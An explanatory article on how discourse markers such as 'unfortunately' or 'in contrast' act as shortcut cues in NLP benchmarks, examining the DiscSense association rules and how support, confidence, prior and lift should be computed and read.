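# Discourse Markers as Shortcuts in NLP Classification Benchmarks

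## Discourse markers, labelled benchmarks and shortcuts

A discourse marker is a word or phrase, such as "however", "so", "likewise" or "sadly", that signals how a clause or sentence relates to its context or to the speaker's attitude. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) train and compare models on benchmarks, which are collections of texts that people have labelled, for example as "positive" or "negative". Some markers appear more often with one label than with another. A customer who writes "unfortunately" in a review is usually about to complain, so a model that has learned this pattern can label many reviews correctly without considering what the customer goes on to say.

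### What a discourse marker does

Fraser (1999), in *What are discourse markers?*, treats a marker as something like a two-place relation between the segment of text it introduces and an earlier segment. In "Sue left very late. But she arrived on time", "but" signals a contrast between her arrival and what a late start would lead one to expect. In "John was tired. So, he left early", "so" presents the leaving as a consequence of the tiredness. "Likewise" signals similarity, as in "The case scratches easily. Likewise, the screen scuffs after a day in a pocket." Researchers who study discourse relations usually call a discourse marker that links two spans of text in this way a connective.

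In "Unfortunately, the shop had closed", the first word conveys the speaker's regret and need not link the sentence to anything earlier. In *Commentary Pragmatic Markers in English*, Fraser (1997) classes it with "sadly" and "curiously" as an assessment marker, separate from discourse markers proper. Work on NLP benchmarks tends to use "discourse marker" more broadly. In *DiscSense*, an attempt to map markers to the labels of existing datasets, Sileo, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2020) call both "happily" and "by contrast" discourse markers.

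Fraser points out that a writer can delete most connectives without changing what the two segments assert, though words like "because" and "while" are exceptions for grammatical reasons. Without a connective, "John was tired. He left early" still asserts both facts, and the reader loses only the explicit hint that the first explains the second. Much the same is true of "unfortunately". When a review opens with "unfortunately" and then reports a broken hinge, both the word and the hinge are evidence for the label, so a classifier's correct answer does not show which of them produced it.

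A word that can be a discourse marker does not always act as one. In Fraser's example, "The book was so good that I read it a second time", "so" only strengthens an adjective. A program that counts every "so" in a set of reviews will mix this use with those that introduce a consequence.

### The benchmark tasks

Work on markers and labels often uses four kinds of task. In sentiment analysis, a model decides whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. In natural language inference (NLI), it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In discourse relation classification, it decides how two neighbouring spans of text are related.

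The table gives one item from each of seven datasets. The CR, SICK and MRPC items come from *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), a toolkit for evaluating sentence representations. The SNLI pair comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), and the MNLI pair comes from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The SST-2 and PDTB items come from DiscSense.

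| Dataset | Sample item | Its label | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank), film reviews | "a quiet, pure, elliptical film" | positive | positive, negative |
| CR (Customer Review), product reviews | "We tried it out christmas night and it worked great." | positive | positive, negative |
| SNLI (Stanford NLI), photo captions | Premise: "A soccer game with multiple males playing." Hypothesis: "Some men are playing a ..." | entailment | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
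| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), ten genres of English | Premise: "I am a lacto-vegetarian." Hypothesis: "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." | neutral | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) | Premise: "A man is sitting on a chair and rubbing his eyes" Hypothesis: "There is no man sitting on a chair and rubbing his eyes" | contradiction | entailment, neutral, contradiction |
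| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus), online news | "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester." Compared with: "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy." | paraphrase | paraphrase, not paraphrase |
| PDTB (Penn Discourse Treebank), newspaper text | "it was censorship" followed by "it was outrageous" | Conjunction | relation senses, among them Conjunction, Contrast, Cause and Restatement |

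The datasets range in size from about 4,000 reviews in CR and 5,700 pairs in MRPC to roughly 70,000 examples in SST-2, 433,000 pairs in MNLI and 570,000 in SNLI. Their labels are not always balanced. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine English tasks that includes SST-2, MNLI and MRPC, notes that 68% of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "paraphrase" is right about two times in three.

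The benchmarks also differ in how they were labelled. For SST-2, SICK and MRPC, annotators judged sentences that already existed. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed a crowd worker a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and asked for three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The worker therefore knew each caption's label before writing it. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers then chose a label afresh, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the official, or "gold", label. Williams and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure for MNLI. Annotators do not always agree on these items; one voted for entailment on the lacto-vegetarian pair.

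The PDTB, by contrast, is meant to add a layer of discourse annotation to a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Webber, Joshi and colleagues. *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation*, by Prasad, Webber and Joshi, describes it as covering both relations signalled by an explicit connective and relations based on the adjacency of two sentences. The pair about censorship is of the second kind, since no "and" or "moreover" joins its halves and the annotator inferred the relation.

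### Why a test set from the same source is not enough

Benchmark builders usually collect one body of examples and split it at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set of examples not used in training. Because both sets come from the same process, statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. It catches one kind of failure, since a model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones.

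A test set does not reveal that a model has learned the wrong rule if that rule also holds in the test set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on a test set with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to use location.

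Two invented product reviews show how a model can use a discourse marker as a shortcut. The first, "Unfortunately, the speaker stopped working within a week", is negative. Model A bases its answer on what happened to the speaker, while Model B answers "negative" whenever a review contains "unfortunately", and both label this review correctly. The second, "Unfortunately, I waited a year before buying this speaker, and I have used it every day since", is positive, but Model B labels it negative.

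Overall accuracy on a test set would barely distinguish the two models. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test reviews contain "unfortunately", that 48 of those are negative, and that the models give the same answers on the other 950. Model B then gets two more reviews wrong than Model A, a gap of 0.2 percentage points that is easy to put down to chance. A larger test set from the same shop would leave the gap at about 0.2 points, and without the two exceptions the scores would have been identical. Examining the exceptions separately could reveal the difference between the models.

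Splitting the data more carefully does not fix this. Bowman and colleagues put each photo caption in only one of the SNLI training, development and test sets, so a model cannot benefit from having seen a premise before. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all three sets under the same instructions. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Since the classifier had no premise to draw inferences from, the hypotheses evidently contain cues, meaning surface features that carry information about the label, and the training and test sets share them. A model that receives both sentences may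 or may not use these cues.

Williams and colleagues gave MNLI two test sets, a "matched" set from the five genres of the training data and a "mismatched" set from five other genres. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. The new genres barely lowered its accuracy, presumably because the task of writing hypotheses had stayed almost the same. Changing the topic or style of the test data may leave a cue untouched, in which case the test won't reveal that a classifier relies on it.

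### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Geirhos and colleagues gave this family of problems its common name, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions, such as real use. The phenomenon was already known by other names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", and they present their paper as a unifying view of it. For labelled text, a shortcut can be defined more specifically as a decision rule, such as Model B's rule about "unfortunately", that works on the benchmark's own test set and fails when the association between cue and label changes.

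A distribution shift occurs when the data on which a model is used or tested follow a different joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) of texts *x* and labels *y* than the training data. Suppose the speaker reviews now come from a hobbyists' forum, where only 25 of the 50 reviews with "unfortunately" are negative. The marker's confidence, which is the share of negatives among reviews that contain it, drops from 96% to 50%, and Model B misclassifies 25 of these reviews instead of two. Its accuracy over all 1,000 reviews falls by only 2.3 points because the other 950 don't contain "unfortunately", so a shortcut based on a rare word can fail badly with little effect on overall accuracy.

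Real datasets also differ in many respects at once. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of its day, scored 86.7% on the SNLI test set after training on SNLI and 60.7% after training on MNLI. The two datasets differ in genre, sentence length and typical hypotheses, so the drop cannot be attributed to any particular cue.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend tests that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and are difficult for most current models. Positive reviews that open with "unfortunately" have a well-defined intended solution, since human readers would agree on the label. Whether current models struggle with them has to be tested, and the answer can change from one generation of models to the next.

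Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish shortcut opportunities, which lie in the data, from the way a model combines features into a decision. Larger datasets do not remove these opportunities. They cite work showing that BERT, a widely used language model, had learned from a dataset of arguments that the word "not" was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance. When researchers removed such superficial correlations, BERT's performance dropped to chance. Counting how often "not" accompanied the correct answer would have revealed the opportunity, but it could not have shown that BERT relied on it.

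### Association, presence and use

The statement that "unfortunately" is a shortcut for negative sentiment packs together several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a marker is associated with a label, for instance that examples paired with "unfortunately" are negative more often than examples in general. This claim is about a dataset, and its strength depends partly on its support, the number of examples behind it. A second claim is that the marker appears in the text, where a model can read it. The most important claim for judging a model is that the model uses the marker, so that its prediction changes because the word is there.

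A marker can be associated with a label, present in the input, or used by the model, and any of these can hold while another fails. "Because" is both associated and present: Gururangan and colleagues found it among the five words most indicative of neutral hypotheses in MNLI, and it occurs in 4.1% of the neutral hypotheses in the training set. "In contrast" would fit well between many premises and the hypotheses that contradict them, but crowd workers who have to write one self-contained sentence have little reason to include it. The association may therefore be real even though the phrase is missing from the input. A model may also make no use of a marker that is present and informative, if the rest of the sentence is enough to determine the label.

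The best-known figures on markers and labels come from DiscSense, by Sileo and colleagues. They cover the markers a model predicted as most plausible before or between sentences, whether or not those markers appeared in the text.

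## How DiscSense links markers to labels

Sileo and colleagues took labelled datasets and used a language model to choose the discourse marker that best fit each example. They then counted how often each marker went with each label. The method needs no new human judgements and can handle many more markers than a hand-made list. But because the model chooses the markers, the meaning of the counts depends on how it learned to choose them.

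### Training a model to choose markers

The training data was the Discovery corpus, which Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues mined from web pages for *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning* (2019). They searched 8.5 billion pairs of neighbouring sentences for those where the second began with an adverb or conjunction followed by a comma, and kept only English sentences of 3 to 32 words. In the pair "Which is best? Undoubtedly, that depends on the person," they removed "undoubtedly" and stored it as the answer, which a model must predict from the remaining text.

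The search did not start from a fixed list, so it found rare markers such as "coincidentally" and "amazingly". The researchers added the Penn Discourse Treebank markers it had missed and dropped any marker with fewer than 10,000 examples, which left 174. The list still includes "this", which the researchers say is not a discourse marker, because the search picks it up when a sentence opens with "This" followed by a comma.

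The version of the corpus used for DiscSense has about 20,000 sentence pairs for each marker, or about 3.5 million in total. This balance prevents a model from scoring well by always predicting "however". It also removes information about how common each marker is, so the model predicts rare markers far more often than writers use them. The published counts imply that it predicted "curiously" for about 4,100 MNLI pairs and "in contrast" for only about 1,600.

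For DiscSense, Sileo and colleagues made two changes to this material. Many pairs in labelled datasets could never appear next to each other in a real text, so no marker would suit them. To cover such cases, the researchers added pairs of sentences that were 2 to 100 sentences apart in their source and labelled them "no marker". To handle datasets of single sentences, such as product reviews, they replaced the first sentence with a placeholder symbol in 10% of the training pairs, which taught the model to choose a marker for a sentence with nothing before it. They then fine-tuned BERT-base, an existing 12-layer language model, on the result for two passes through the data.

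### From choices to a table of associations

For two sentences *s*₁ and *s*₂, the model computes a probability for every marker, and the predicted marker is the one with the highest:

*m̂* = the marker *m* that maximises P(*m* | *s*₁, *s*₂)

Sileo and colleagues computed *m̂* for the examples in about two dozen labelled datasets, using the placeholder as *s*₁ when a dataset contained single sentences. They paired each example's predicted marker with the label that people had given the example. They then discarded examples in the "no marker" class and any marker that the model had predicted fewer than 20 times in the dataset. From the remaining pairs they extracted about 2,900 rules of the form "if the marker is *m*, the label is *y*".

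In the CR product reviews, for instance, "sadly" was the most plausible opening for 21 reviews, 20 of which were negative. The rule therefore has a support of 20 and a confidence of 95.2%, compared with a prior of 36.6%, the share of all CR reviews that are negative. The table shows a selection of rules. SarcasmV2, the one dataset not yet described, has about 9,000 items labelled as sarcastic or not. The priors come from the table that Sileo and colleagues released with their code, because the paper's printed priors are much lower and do not match the datasets' actual label shares.

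| Dataset | Label | Predicted marker | Support | Confidence | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | negative | unfortunately | 66 | 100.0% | 36.6% |
| CR | negative | sadly | 20 | 95.2% | 36.6% |
| CR | positive | regardless | 31 | 96.9% | 63.4% |
| SST-2 | negative | unfortunately | 240 | 96.0% | 44.3% |
| SST-2 | negative | as a result | 65 | 94.2% | 44.3% |
| SST-2 | positive | nonetheless | 383 | 93.4% | 55.7% |
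| MNLI | contradiction | in contrast | 1,182 | 74.1% | 33.3% |
| MNLI | contradiction | curiously | 2,912 | 70.8% | 33.3% |
| MNLI | entailment | in turn | 7,475 | 65.4% | 33.4% |
| MNLI | neutral | for instance | 177 | 70.8% | 33.3% |
| SICK | contradiction | technically | 29 | 87.9% | 14.8% |
| SICK | neutral | meanwhile | 155 | 92.8% | 56.4% |
| MRPC | paraphrase | similarly | 85 | 87.6% | 67.5% |
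| MRPC | not paraphrase | elsewhere | 30 | 81.1% | 32.5% |
| SarcasmV2 | sarcasm | seriously | 225 | 71.2% | 49.9% |

Some rows are easy to guess, such as "unfortunately" for negative reviews and "similarly" for paraphrases. The link between "curiously" and contradiction is less obvious, but one of the Discovery pairs containing the word helps to explain it. The first sentence describes a puncture the size of a large pea, and the second reports almost no blood. "Curiously" introduces something the reader would not expect after the first sentence, much as a hypothesis that contradicts its premise is unexpected.

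The link between "seriously" and sarcasm makes sense given how people use the word in conversation. Sileo and colleagues suggest that it introduces a sarcastic comment on the previous sentence rather than a serious message. Another row of their released table fits this reading. In a dataset of sentences rated for formality, all 35 sentences for which the model chose "seriously" were labeled low in formality.

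Even the strongest rules cover few examples. The model predicted "unfortunately" for about 250 SST-2 examples and "in contrast" for about 1,600 MNLI pairs, roughly 0.4% of each dataset.

### How far to trust the predicted markers

The fine-tuned BERT correctly predicted the writer's marker for 32.9% of the Discovery pairs kept out of training, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The best earlier result was 22.2%, from a Bi-LSTM (an older kind of neural network) that encoded the two sentences separately before comparing them.

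An accuracy of one in three is better than it sounds, because several markers often fit between the same two sentences. *DisSent* (Nie, Bennett and Goodman, 2017) gives the example "Bob saw Alice was at the party, (then|so|but) he went home", where all three words are possible but each changes the meaning. Other markers are close to synonyms. Predicting "sadly" where the writer used "unfortunately" counts as an error, but it hardly matters when the aim is to learn which markers go with negative reviews.

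People find the task hard too. Malmi, Pighin and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Prediction of Discourse Connectives*, collected pairs of neighbouring sentences from the English Wikipedia and removed any connective that opened the second. Sileo and colleagues call this dataset Wiki20 because it has 20 possible answers, 19 connectives and "no connective". Three native speakers of English picked an answer for each of 10,000 test pairs, and they matched the original text 23.1% of the time. At least two agreed on 57.1% of the pairs, and all three on 11.4%. They often chose "no connective", though the instructions reserved it for pairs where every connective would sound wrong or the sentences seemed unrelated.

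The BERT model trained on Discovery scored 30.6% on Wiki20, and 47.6% after one further pass of training on Wiki20's own examples. Both scores beat the human raters, but they measure agreement with whatever one Wikipedia editor happened to write. Malmi and colleagues also compared the raters with their own attention-based model. On the full test set, the model had the higher F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), 31.8 against 23.7. They then removed every pair for which the original text, the raters' majority or the model had "no connective", and kept only those on which at least two raters agreed. On the remaining 3,204 pairs, the raters scored 42.0 and the model 36.7. DiscSense lists the attention-based model's F1 score of 31.8 as its accuracy, which was actually 32.7%, so BERT was slightly behind that model before the extra training.

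For DiscSense, the model's improvement on Wiki20 from 30.6% to 47.6% after one pass of training matters more than the comparison with humans. Without that training, the model did slightly worse on Wiki20 than on web text, even though it had only 20 options instead of 174. Some of that weakness must come from Wiki20's different style and its "no connective" class, since the training helped so much. Photo captions and fragments of film reviews are probably further from ordinary web prose than Wikipedia is, but no one can fine-tune the model on them in the same way because these datasets do not include the marker a writer would have put between the sentences.

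Pretrained models scored higher in a different test. In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021), they rated the original connective above 65 alternatives about half the time on Penn Discourse Treebank text. The score is not comparable to the 32.9%, because that test used connectives as they occur in newspaper articles, where common ones such as "but" presumably make up much of the total.

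The confidence figures are correct even if the model predicts the wrong markers. If it predicts "unfortunately" for 250 film-review snippets and 240 of them are negative, the confidence is 96%, whatever marker a human writer would have used. Random errors also cannot create a strong association on a large sample, because a marker chosen without regard to the text would have a confidence close to the prior. The model's errors do make it less certain what each marker in the table represents. The row for "unfortunately" covers the examples for which the model predicts that word, which may or may not be the examples that English speakers would introduce with it.

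The Penn Discourse Treebank gives the best evidence that the names are often apt. Sileo and colleagues used its pairs that have no connective. Only 5.4% of those pairs are labeled Contrast, but the share is 61.4% among pairs for which the model chose "but". Similarly, 3.7% of the pairs are labeled Instantiation, compared with 65.1% of those for which the model chose "for instance". They also note that the top markers for these relations resemble those in English DimLex, a lexicon that links markers to discourse relations.

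### The same label in different datasets

If a marker is associated with a label because of what both mean, it should also be associated with that label in other datasets. "Unfortunately" is the top marker for negative sentiment in both CR, which contains product reviews, and SST-2, which contains film reviews. The second is "sadly" in CR and "as a result" in SST-2. The lists for positive sentiment share no markers. CR has "regardless" and "fortunately", while SST-2 has "nonetheless" and "nevertheless". One guess is that film critics often concede a fault before they praise. The published lists give only the top two markers for each label, so a marker missing from a list may have ranked third.

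The markers linked to NLI labels vary more across datasets than those linked to sentiment labels. The top markers for contradiction are "in contrast" and "curiously" in MNLI, but "technically" and "rather" in SICK. "Technically" is especially inconsistent, as it is associated with contradiction in SICK (87.9%), entailment in the smaller inference dataset RTE (72.7%), and the absence of sarcasm in SarcasmV2 (72.3%). Each of these three percentages is based on fewer than 60 examples, so some of the variation may be noise.

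The markers linked to the neutral label probably reflect how people built each dataset. In SICK, the top markers are "meanwhile" and "elsewhere", and a typical neutral pair describes a man puking and a man eating. These are separate scenes, as "elsewhere" suggests. In MNLI, the top markers are "for instance" and "for example". Gururangan and colleagues found that crowd workers who need a sentence that might be true often add a plausible detail to the premise, and such a detail reads naturally after "for instance". The neutral label therefore covers rather different relations in the two datasets.

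Entailment has the most consistent marker across datasets. "In turn" ranks first for entailment in MNLI (65.4%) and SICK (64.0%), and for sentence pairs rated as similar in STS, a dataset of similarity judgements (60.2%). It ranks second in RTE (66.9%). Nothing in the meaning of "in turn" suggests that one sentence follows logically from another. The model may predict it when two sentences share many words, which would make it a sign of overlap more than of entailment. SNLI cannot be compared because the tables in the paper and on the project page have no rows for it, although Sileo and colleagues list it among their datasets.

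### What a predicted marker tells about a text

The model takes two sentences and predicts a marker from their text, choosing one of 174 words or phrases or "no marker". This sorts a dataset into 175 groups, and the DiscSense table lists groups in which one label is unusually common. The predicted marker need not occur in any of the examples in its group. One negative CR review in the DiscSense paper reads "the customer support is pathetic." It would fit well after "unfortunately", but the review doesn't contain that word, so a sentiment classifier trained on CR could use only words that are there, such as "pathetic".

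An observed marker, one already in the text, may even make the model less likely to predict the same marker. The Discovery sentences had their opening markers removed before training, so the model learned to supply a missing word. If a review already opens with "unfortunately", adding another in front of it would sound absurd, and the model has presumably learned few such contexts.

It is also unclear how much of the relation between two sentences the predicted marker captures. In their 2019 paper, Sileo and colleagues tested this with the bag-of-words classifier fastText, which recovered the marker 18.6% of the time from the second sentence alone and 21.9% from both. When they replaced each second sentence with a random one from another pair with the same marker, accuracy rose to 24.8%, even though the two sentences were now unrelated. FastText was evidently relying on single words in each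 sentence, as when "secondly" in one makes "thirdly" likely before the next. BERT can combine information across sentences in ways that fastText cannot, but the DiscSense paper does not include a shuffling test for it.

Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so words such as "no" and "never" are themselves cues for the label in SNLI and MNLI. If the marker model predicts "in contrast" more often when the second sentence contains "never", then part of the 74.1% reflects this annotation artifact, but the table doesn't show how much. One could test this by replacing the MNLI premise with the placeholder and predicting the markers again. If "in contrast" were still strongly linked to contradiction, the link would have to come from the hypothesis alone.

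Meaning alone may explain the association, since contradictory sentences suit "in contrast". A dataset with no artifacts would produce the same row. A high confidence in DiscSense therefore does not show whether the dataset is flawed. It also does not show how a classifier trained on the dataset would behave, because the experiment did not include one.

Sileo and colleagues proposed three uses for DiscSense, and did not present it as evidence of shortcuts. First, the associations describe what markers convey, including connotations such as sarcasm that discourse theories tend to leave out, which could help language learners, writing tools and linguists. Second, they can serve as a sanity check on a dataset, because a class called "contradiction" should be associated with markers that signal contradiction. Third, they help explain why training a model to predict markers improves its sentence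 representations for other tasks.

The sanity check is the use most relevant to artifacts, but it is crude. MNLI passes, with "in contrast" as its top marker. SICK's "technically" looks like a failure, but the cause could be the dataset, the marker model's unfamiliarity with captions, or the small number of examples (29 out of 33).

### Counting the markers that are in the text

Any claim about shortcuts would first require counting the markers that appear in the text of the same datasets. For each marker, one would count how many of the examples containing it carry each label. For sentence pairs, one would also record which sentence contains the marker, because a classifier that sees only hypotheses cannot use a marker in the premise. One would also have to check that the word is acting as a discourse marker. Comparing these counts with the DiscSense figures would show which of the 2,900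 associations correspond to a word that a classifier could read.

In *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?*, Li, Allein and colleagues (2023), including Sileo, searched for one-word connectives in several of the datasets that DiscSense covers. Two annotators checked that each word was used as a connective, agreeing 98.8% of the time on a sample of 150 sentences. Connectives occur in 2,603 of 3,775 CR reviews, 1,245 of 1,821 SST-2 test sentences and 1,244 of 1,725 MRPC test pairs, or roughly 70% in each case.

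Those totals do not show how the connectives divide between labels, and the list leaves out the markers that matter most for DiscSense. Li and colleagues kept only connectives among the most frequent 5% of words in each dataset, and they do not count "unfortunately" as a connective. They give a breakdown by label for one word, "instead". Of the SST-2 reviews that contain it, 58% are negative and 20% positive, which they call a spurious correlation. SST-2 has only two labels, so the remaining 22% is unexplained and the exact numbers should be treated with caution, but negative reviews clearly outnumber positive ones.

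For MNLI, Williams and colleagues tagged development pairs that contain a discourse marker such as "yet", "however", "but", "thus" or "despite". These make up 14% of the pairs, compared with less than 1% in SNLI. The most frequent label among them is neutral, at 34%, almost exactly what three balanced labels would give. As a group, then, observed markers in MNLI are close to useless for guessing the label. Individual markers could still be useful, because if "but" leaned towards contradiction and "thus" towards entailment, the two could cancel out.

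Gururangan and colleagues counted individual words, and their results differ from DiscSense's. The word that stands out in neutral MNLI hypotheses is "because", while DiscSense's predicted markers are "for instance" and "for example". For contradiction, the observed cues are negations, and the predicted markers are "in contrast" and "curiously". Both methods find real associations with the labels, but a classifier could use only the observed words as cues.

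Ein-Dor, Shnayderman and colleagues (2022), in *Fortunately, Discourse Markers Can Enhance Language Models for Sentiment Analysis*, reversed DiscSense's approach by starting with observed markers and predicting labels. They collected the 1,000 most common sentence openings in newspaper and journal articles from each field, such as finance or science, and used a sentiment model to label up to 1,000 sentences for each opening. They kept an opening if at least 85% of the confidently labelled sentences had the same sentiment and the result was statistically significant. "Unfortunately" and "sadly" were negative markers in finance and sports, but the list for science has "regrettably" and "curiously" instead.

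The science list also includes "women" as a negative opening, because scientific sentences that begin with the word often discuss oppression or deprivation. A word can therefore correlate with a label solely because of the text's topic. The labels in this study came from a model that had learned sentiment from sentences following 11 markers, including "unfortunately" and "sadly", so the results for those 11 markers are partly circular.

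None of these studies reports how often each label's examples contain "unfortunately" in CR or SST-2, or "in contrast" in MNLI. The datasets are public, so a text search would give initial counts.

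## Measuring an association with support and confidence

Each row of the DiscSense table is an association rule, a kind of statement that database researchers devised to describe shop sales. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) wanted to find rules such as "90% of purchases with bread and butter also include milk" in retailers' records, and they measured each rule by its support and confidence. Support is the share of all purchases that contain every item in the rule, here bread, butter and milk. Confidence is the share of purchases with bread and butter that also include milk.

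Sileo and colleagues treated each labelled example as a purchase of two items, a predicted marker and a label. For the method, they cite a survey by Hipp, Güntzer and Nakhaeizadeh, *Algorithms for Association Rule Mining* (2000), which defines support and confidence as they do.

### Four quantities

Take a dataset of N examples. Suppose that n(m) of them have the marker *m*, n(y) carry the label *y*, and n(m, y) have both. Then:

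- support = n(m, y)
- confidence = P(y | m) = n(m, y) / n(m)
- prior = P(y) = n(y) / N
- lift = confidence / prior

Agrawal and colleagues define support as a count divided by N, the number of examples, while DiscSense uses the plain count. For example, if 400 of 1,000 reviews are negative, and 48 of the 50 reviews that contain "unfortunately" are negative, the rule linking "unfortunately" to negative reviews has a support count of 48, a confidence of 96%, a prior of 40% and a lift of 2.4.

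A lift of 1 means that the label is equally common with and without the marker, and a lift below 1 means that it is rarer with the marker. Lift cannot exceed 1 / prior, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. If a label covers two thirds of a dataset, even a marker that appears only in examples with that label has a lift of just 1.5.

Confidence depends on the direction of the rule. About 74% of the MNLI pairs for which the model predicted "in contrast" are contradictions, but the model predicted "in contrast" for only about 0.9% of the contradictions in MNLI. A marker can therefore have high confidence for a label even if the model predicts it for very few of that label's examples.

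### Working back from the published rows

The DiscSense paper describes support, in the caption of its main table, as the number of examples for which the model predicted the marker. That is n(m), but the published figures fit only if support is n(m, y).

The rule for "sadly" in the CR product reviews has a support of 20 and a confidence of 95.2%. The support appears to count only the negative reviews for which the model predicted "sadly". The total number of reviews with that prediction would then be n(m) = 20 / 0.952 ≈ 21, and 20 of 21 is 95.2%. The total can't be 20, because the share of negatives among 20 reviews would have to be a multiple of 5%.

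The same is true of the rule for "similarly" in MRPC. Its support is 85 and its confidence is 87.6%, which implies a total of 97 pairs (85 / 0.876). If 85 were the total, as in the caption's definition, the closest possible confidences would be 87.1% (74 of 85) and 88.2% (75 of 85).

Rows with large support don't show whether support counts all predictions for inputs containing the marker or only those with the associated label. For example, "in contrast" in MNLI has a support of 1,182 and a confidence of 74.1%, which could mean either 1,182 of about 1,595 predictions or 876 of 1,182.

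A marker that appears in two rows of the same dataset gives another check. In STAC, a dataset of dialogue labelled with discourse relations, "finally" has a support of 130 for Result and 29 for Sequence, so support cannot be the total number of times the model predicted "finally". Dividing each support by its confidence (46.9% and 10.5%) gives that total, about 277 in both cases.

The paper's minimum of 20 seems to apply to the joint count as well. Sileo and colleagues write that they dropped markers predicted fewer than 20 times in a dataset, but every row they list has a support of at least 20, even for labels so rare that the top marker's confidence is under 2%. If the minimum applied only to n(m), some rows for rare labels would surely have a support of 3 or 5.

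This minimum probably inflates the average confidence of rows with supports just above 20, because it excludes rules that fell just short by chance. For example, "sadly" was predicted for 21 reviews, so its rule could enter the table only if at least 20 of them were negative, for a confidence of 95.2% or 100%. With 19 negative reviews, its confidence would have been 90.5% and the table would have omitted it.

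### Two sets of priors

The DiscSense paper and the table that Sileo and colleagues released with their code have the same support and confidence values in all but a few rows, but their priors differ. Every example has a label, so the priors for each dataset should sum to 100%. In the paper, the priors for the three MNLI labels are 16.9%, 17.0% and 16.9%, which sum to 50.8%, and those for the two MRPC labels sum to 52.6%.

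The paper does not explain the figures, but the researchers may have counted labels only among examples that received a marker, then divided by all examples, including those in the "no marker" class.

The released priors are mostly the paper's figures scaled up to total 100%. For MRPC paraphrases, 35.5 / 52.6 gives 67.5%, close to the 68% that GLUE gives for the same dataset. The correction changes the lifts a good deal:

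| Marker and label | Examples | Confidence | Prior and lift (paper) | Prior and lift (released table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarly, paraphrase (MRPC) | 85 of 97 | 87.6% | 35.5%, 2.5 | 67.5%, 1.3 |
| elsewhere, not paraphrase (MRPC) | 30 of 37 | 81.1% | 17.1%, 4.7 | 32.5%, 2.5 |
| in contrast, contradiction (MNLI) | 1,182 of about 1,595 | 74.1% | 16.9%, 4.4 | 33.3%, 2.2 |
| sadly, negative (CR) | 20 of 21 | 95.2% | 21.8%, 4.4 | 36.6%, 2.6 |
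| this, circumstance (GUM) | 24 of 68 | 35.3% | 7.5%, 4.7 | 57.8%, 0.6 |

Scaling works only when the table lists every label in the dataset. For GUM, another dataset of discourse relations, the table lists only "circumstance" and "condition", which are scaled as if they were the whole dataset. As a result, "this" goes from a strong sign of "circumstance" to a sign against it, and neither prior is reliable.

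In a small dataset of arguments rated for persuasiveness, only the "common knowledge" type of premise has any rules, so its prior came out as 100.0%. But "undoubtedly" has a confidence of 85.7% for this type, so some premises must be of other types, and the prior can't be this type's share of all premises.

A subtler error affects the released priors for the Penn Discourse Treebank. They add up to 100% across both the broad relation classes and the finer senses within them, so the 5.4% for Contrast, a fine sense, is too low. The nine fine senses in the table total 42.5%, and Contrast makes up about 13% of that. Using 13% as the prior lowers the lift of "but" from 11 to about 5, which is still a strong association.

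Anyone who needs a prior should recompute it from the dataset by counting labels over the same examples used to count n(m). Confidence does not have this problem because its formula does not contain N.

### Why "elsewhere" tells more than "similarly"

"Similarly" has the higher confidence of the two MRPC rows, 87.6% against 81.1%. But 67.5% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases and only 32.5% are not. A program that labels every pair a paraphrase gets 85 of the 97 "similarly" pairs right, and adding the rule "if the marker is 'similarly', label the pair a paraphrase" changes none of its labels.

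The same program gets only 7 of the 37 "elsewhere" pairs right. With the rule "if the marker is 'elsewhere', answer not paraphrase", it gets 30 right, a gain of 23 pairs. This rule's confidence is lower, but the marker is far more useful because it predicts a different label from the obvious guess.

Hahsler points out in *A Probabilistic Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* that common labels produce high confidence even when there is no association. Some DiscSense rows show this effect. "Specifically" ranks second among the markers for similar sentence pairs in STS, with a confidence of 51.0%, although 56.5% of all pairs are similar. Similar pairs are therefore less common with this marker than on average, though with 49 examples the difference could easily be chance.

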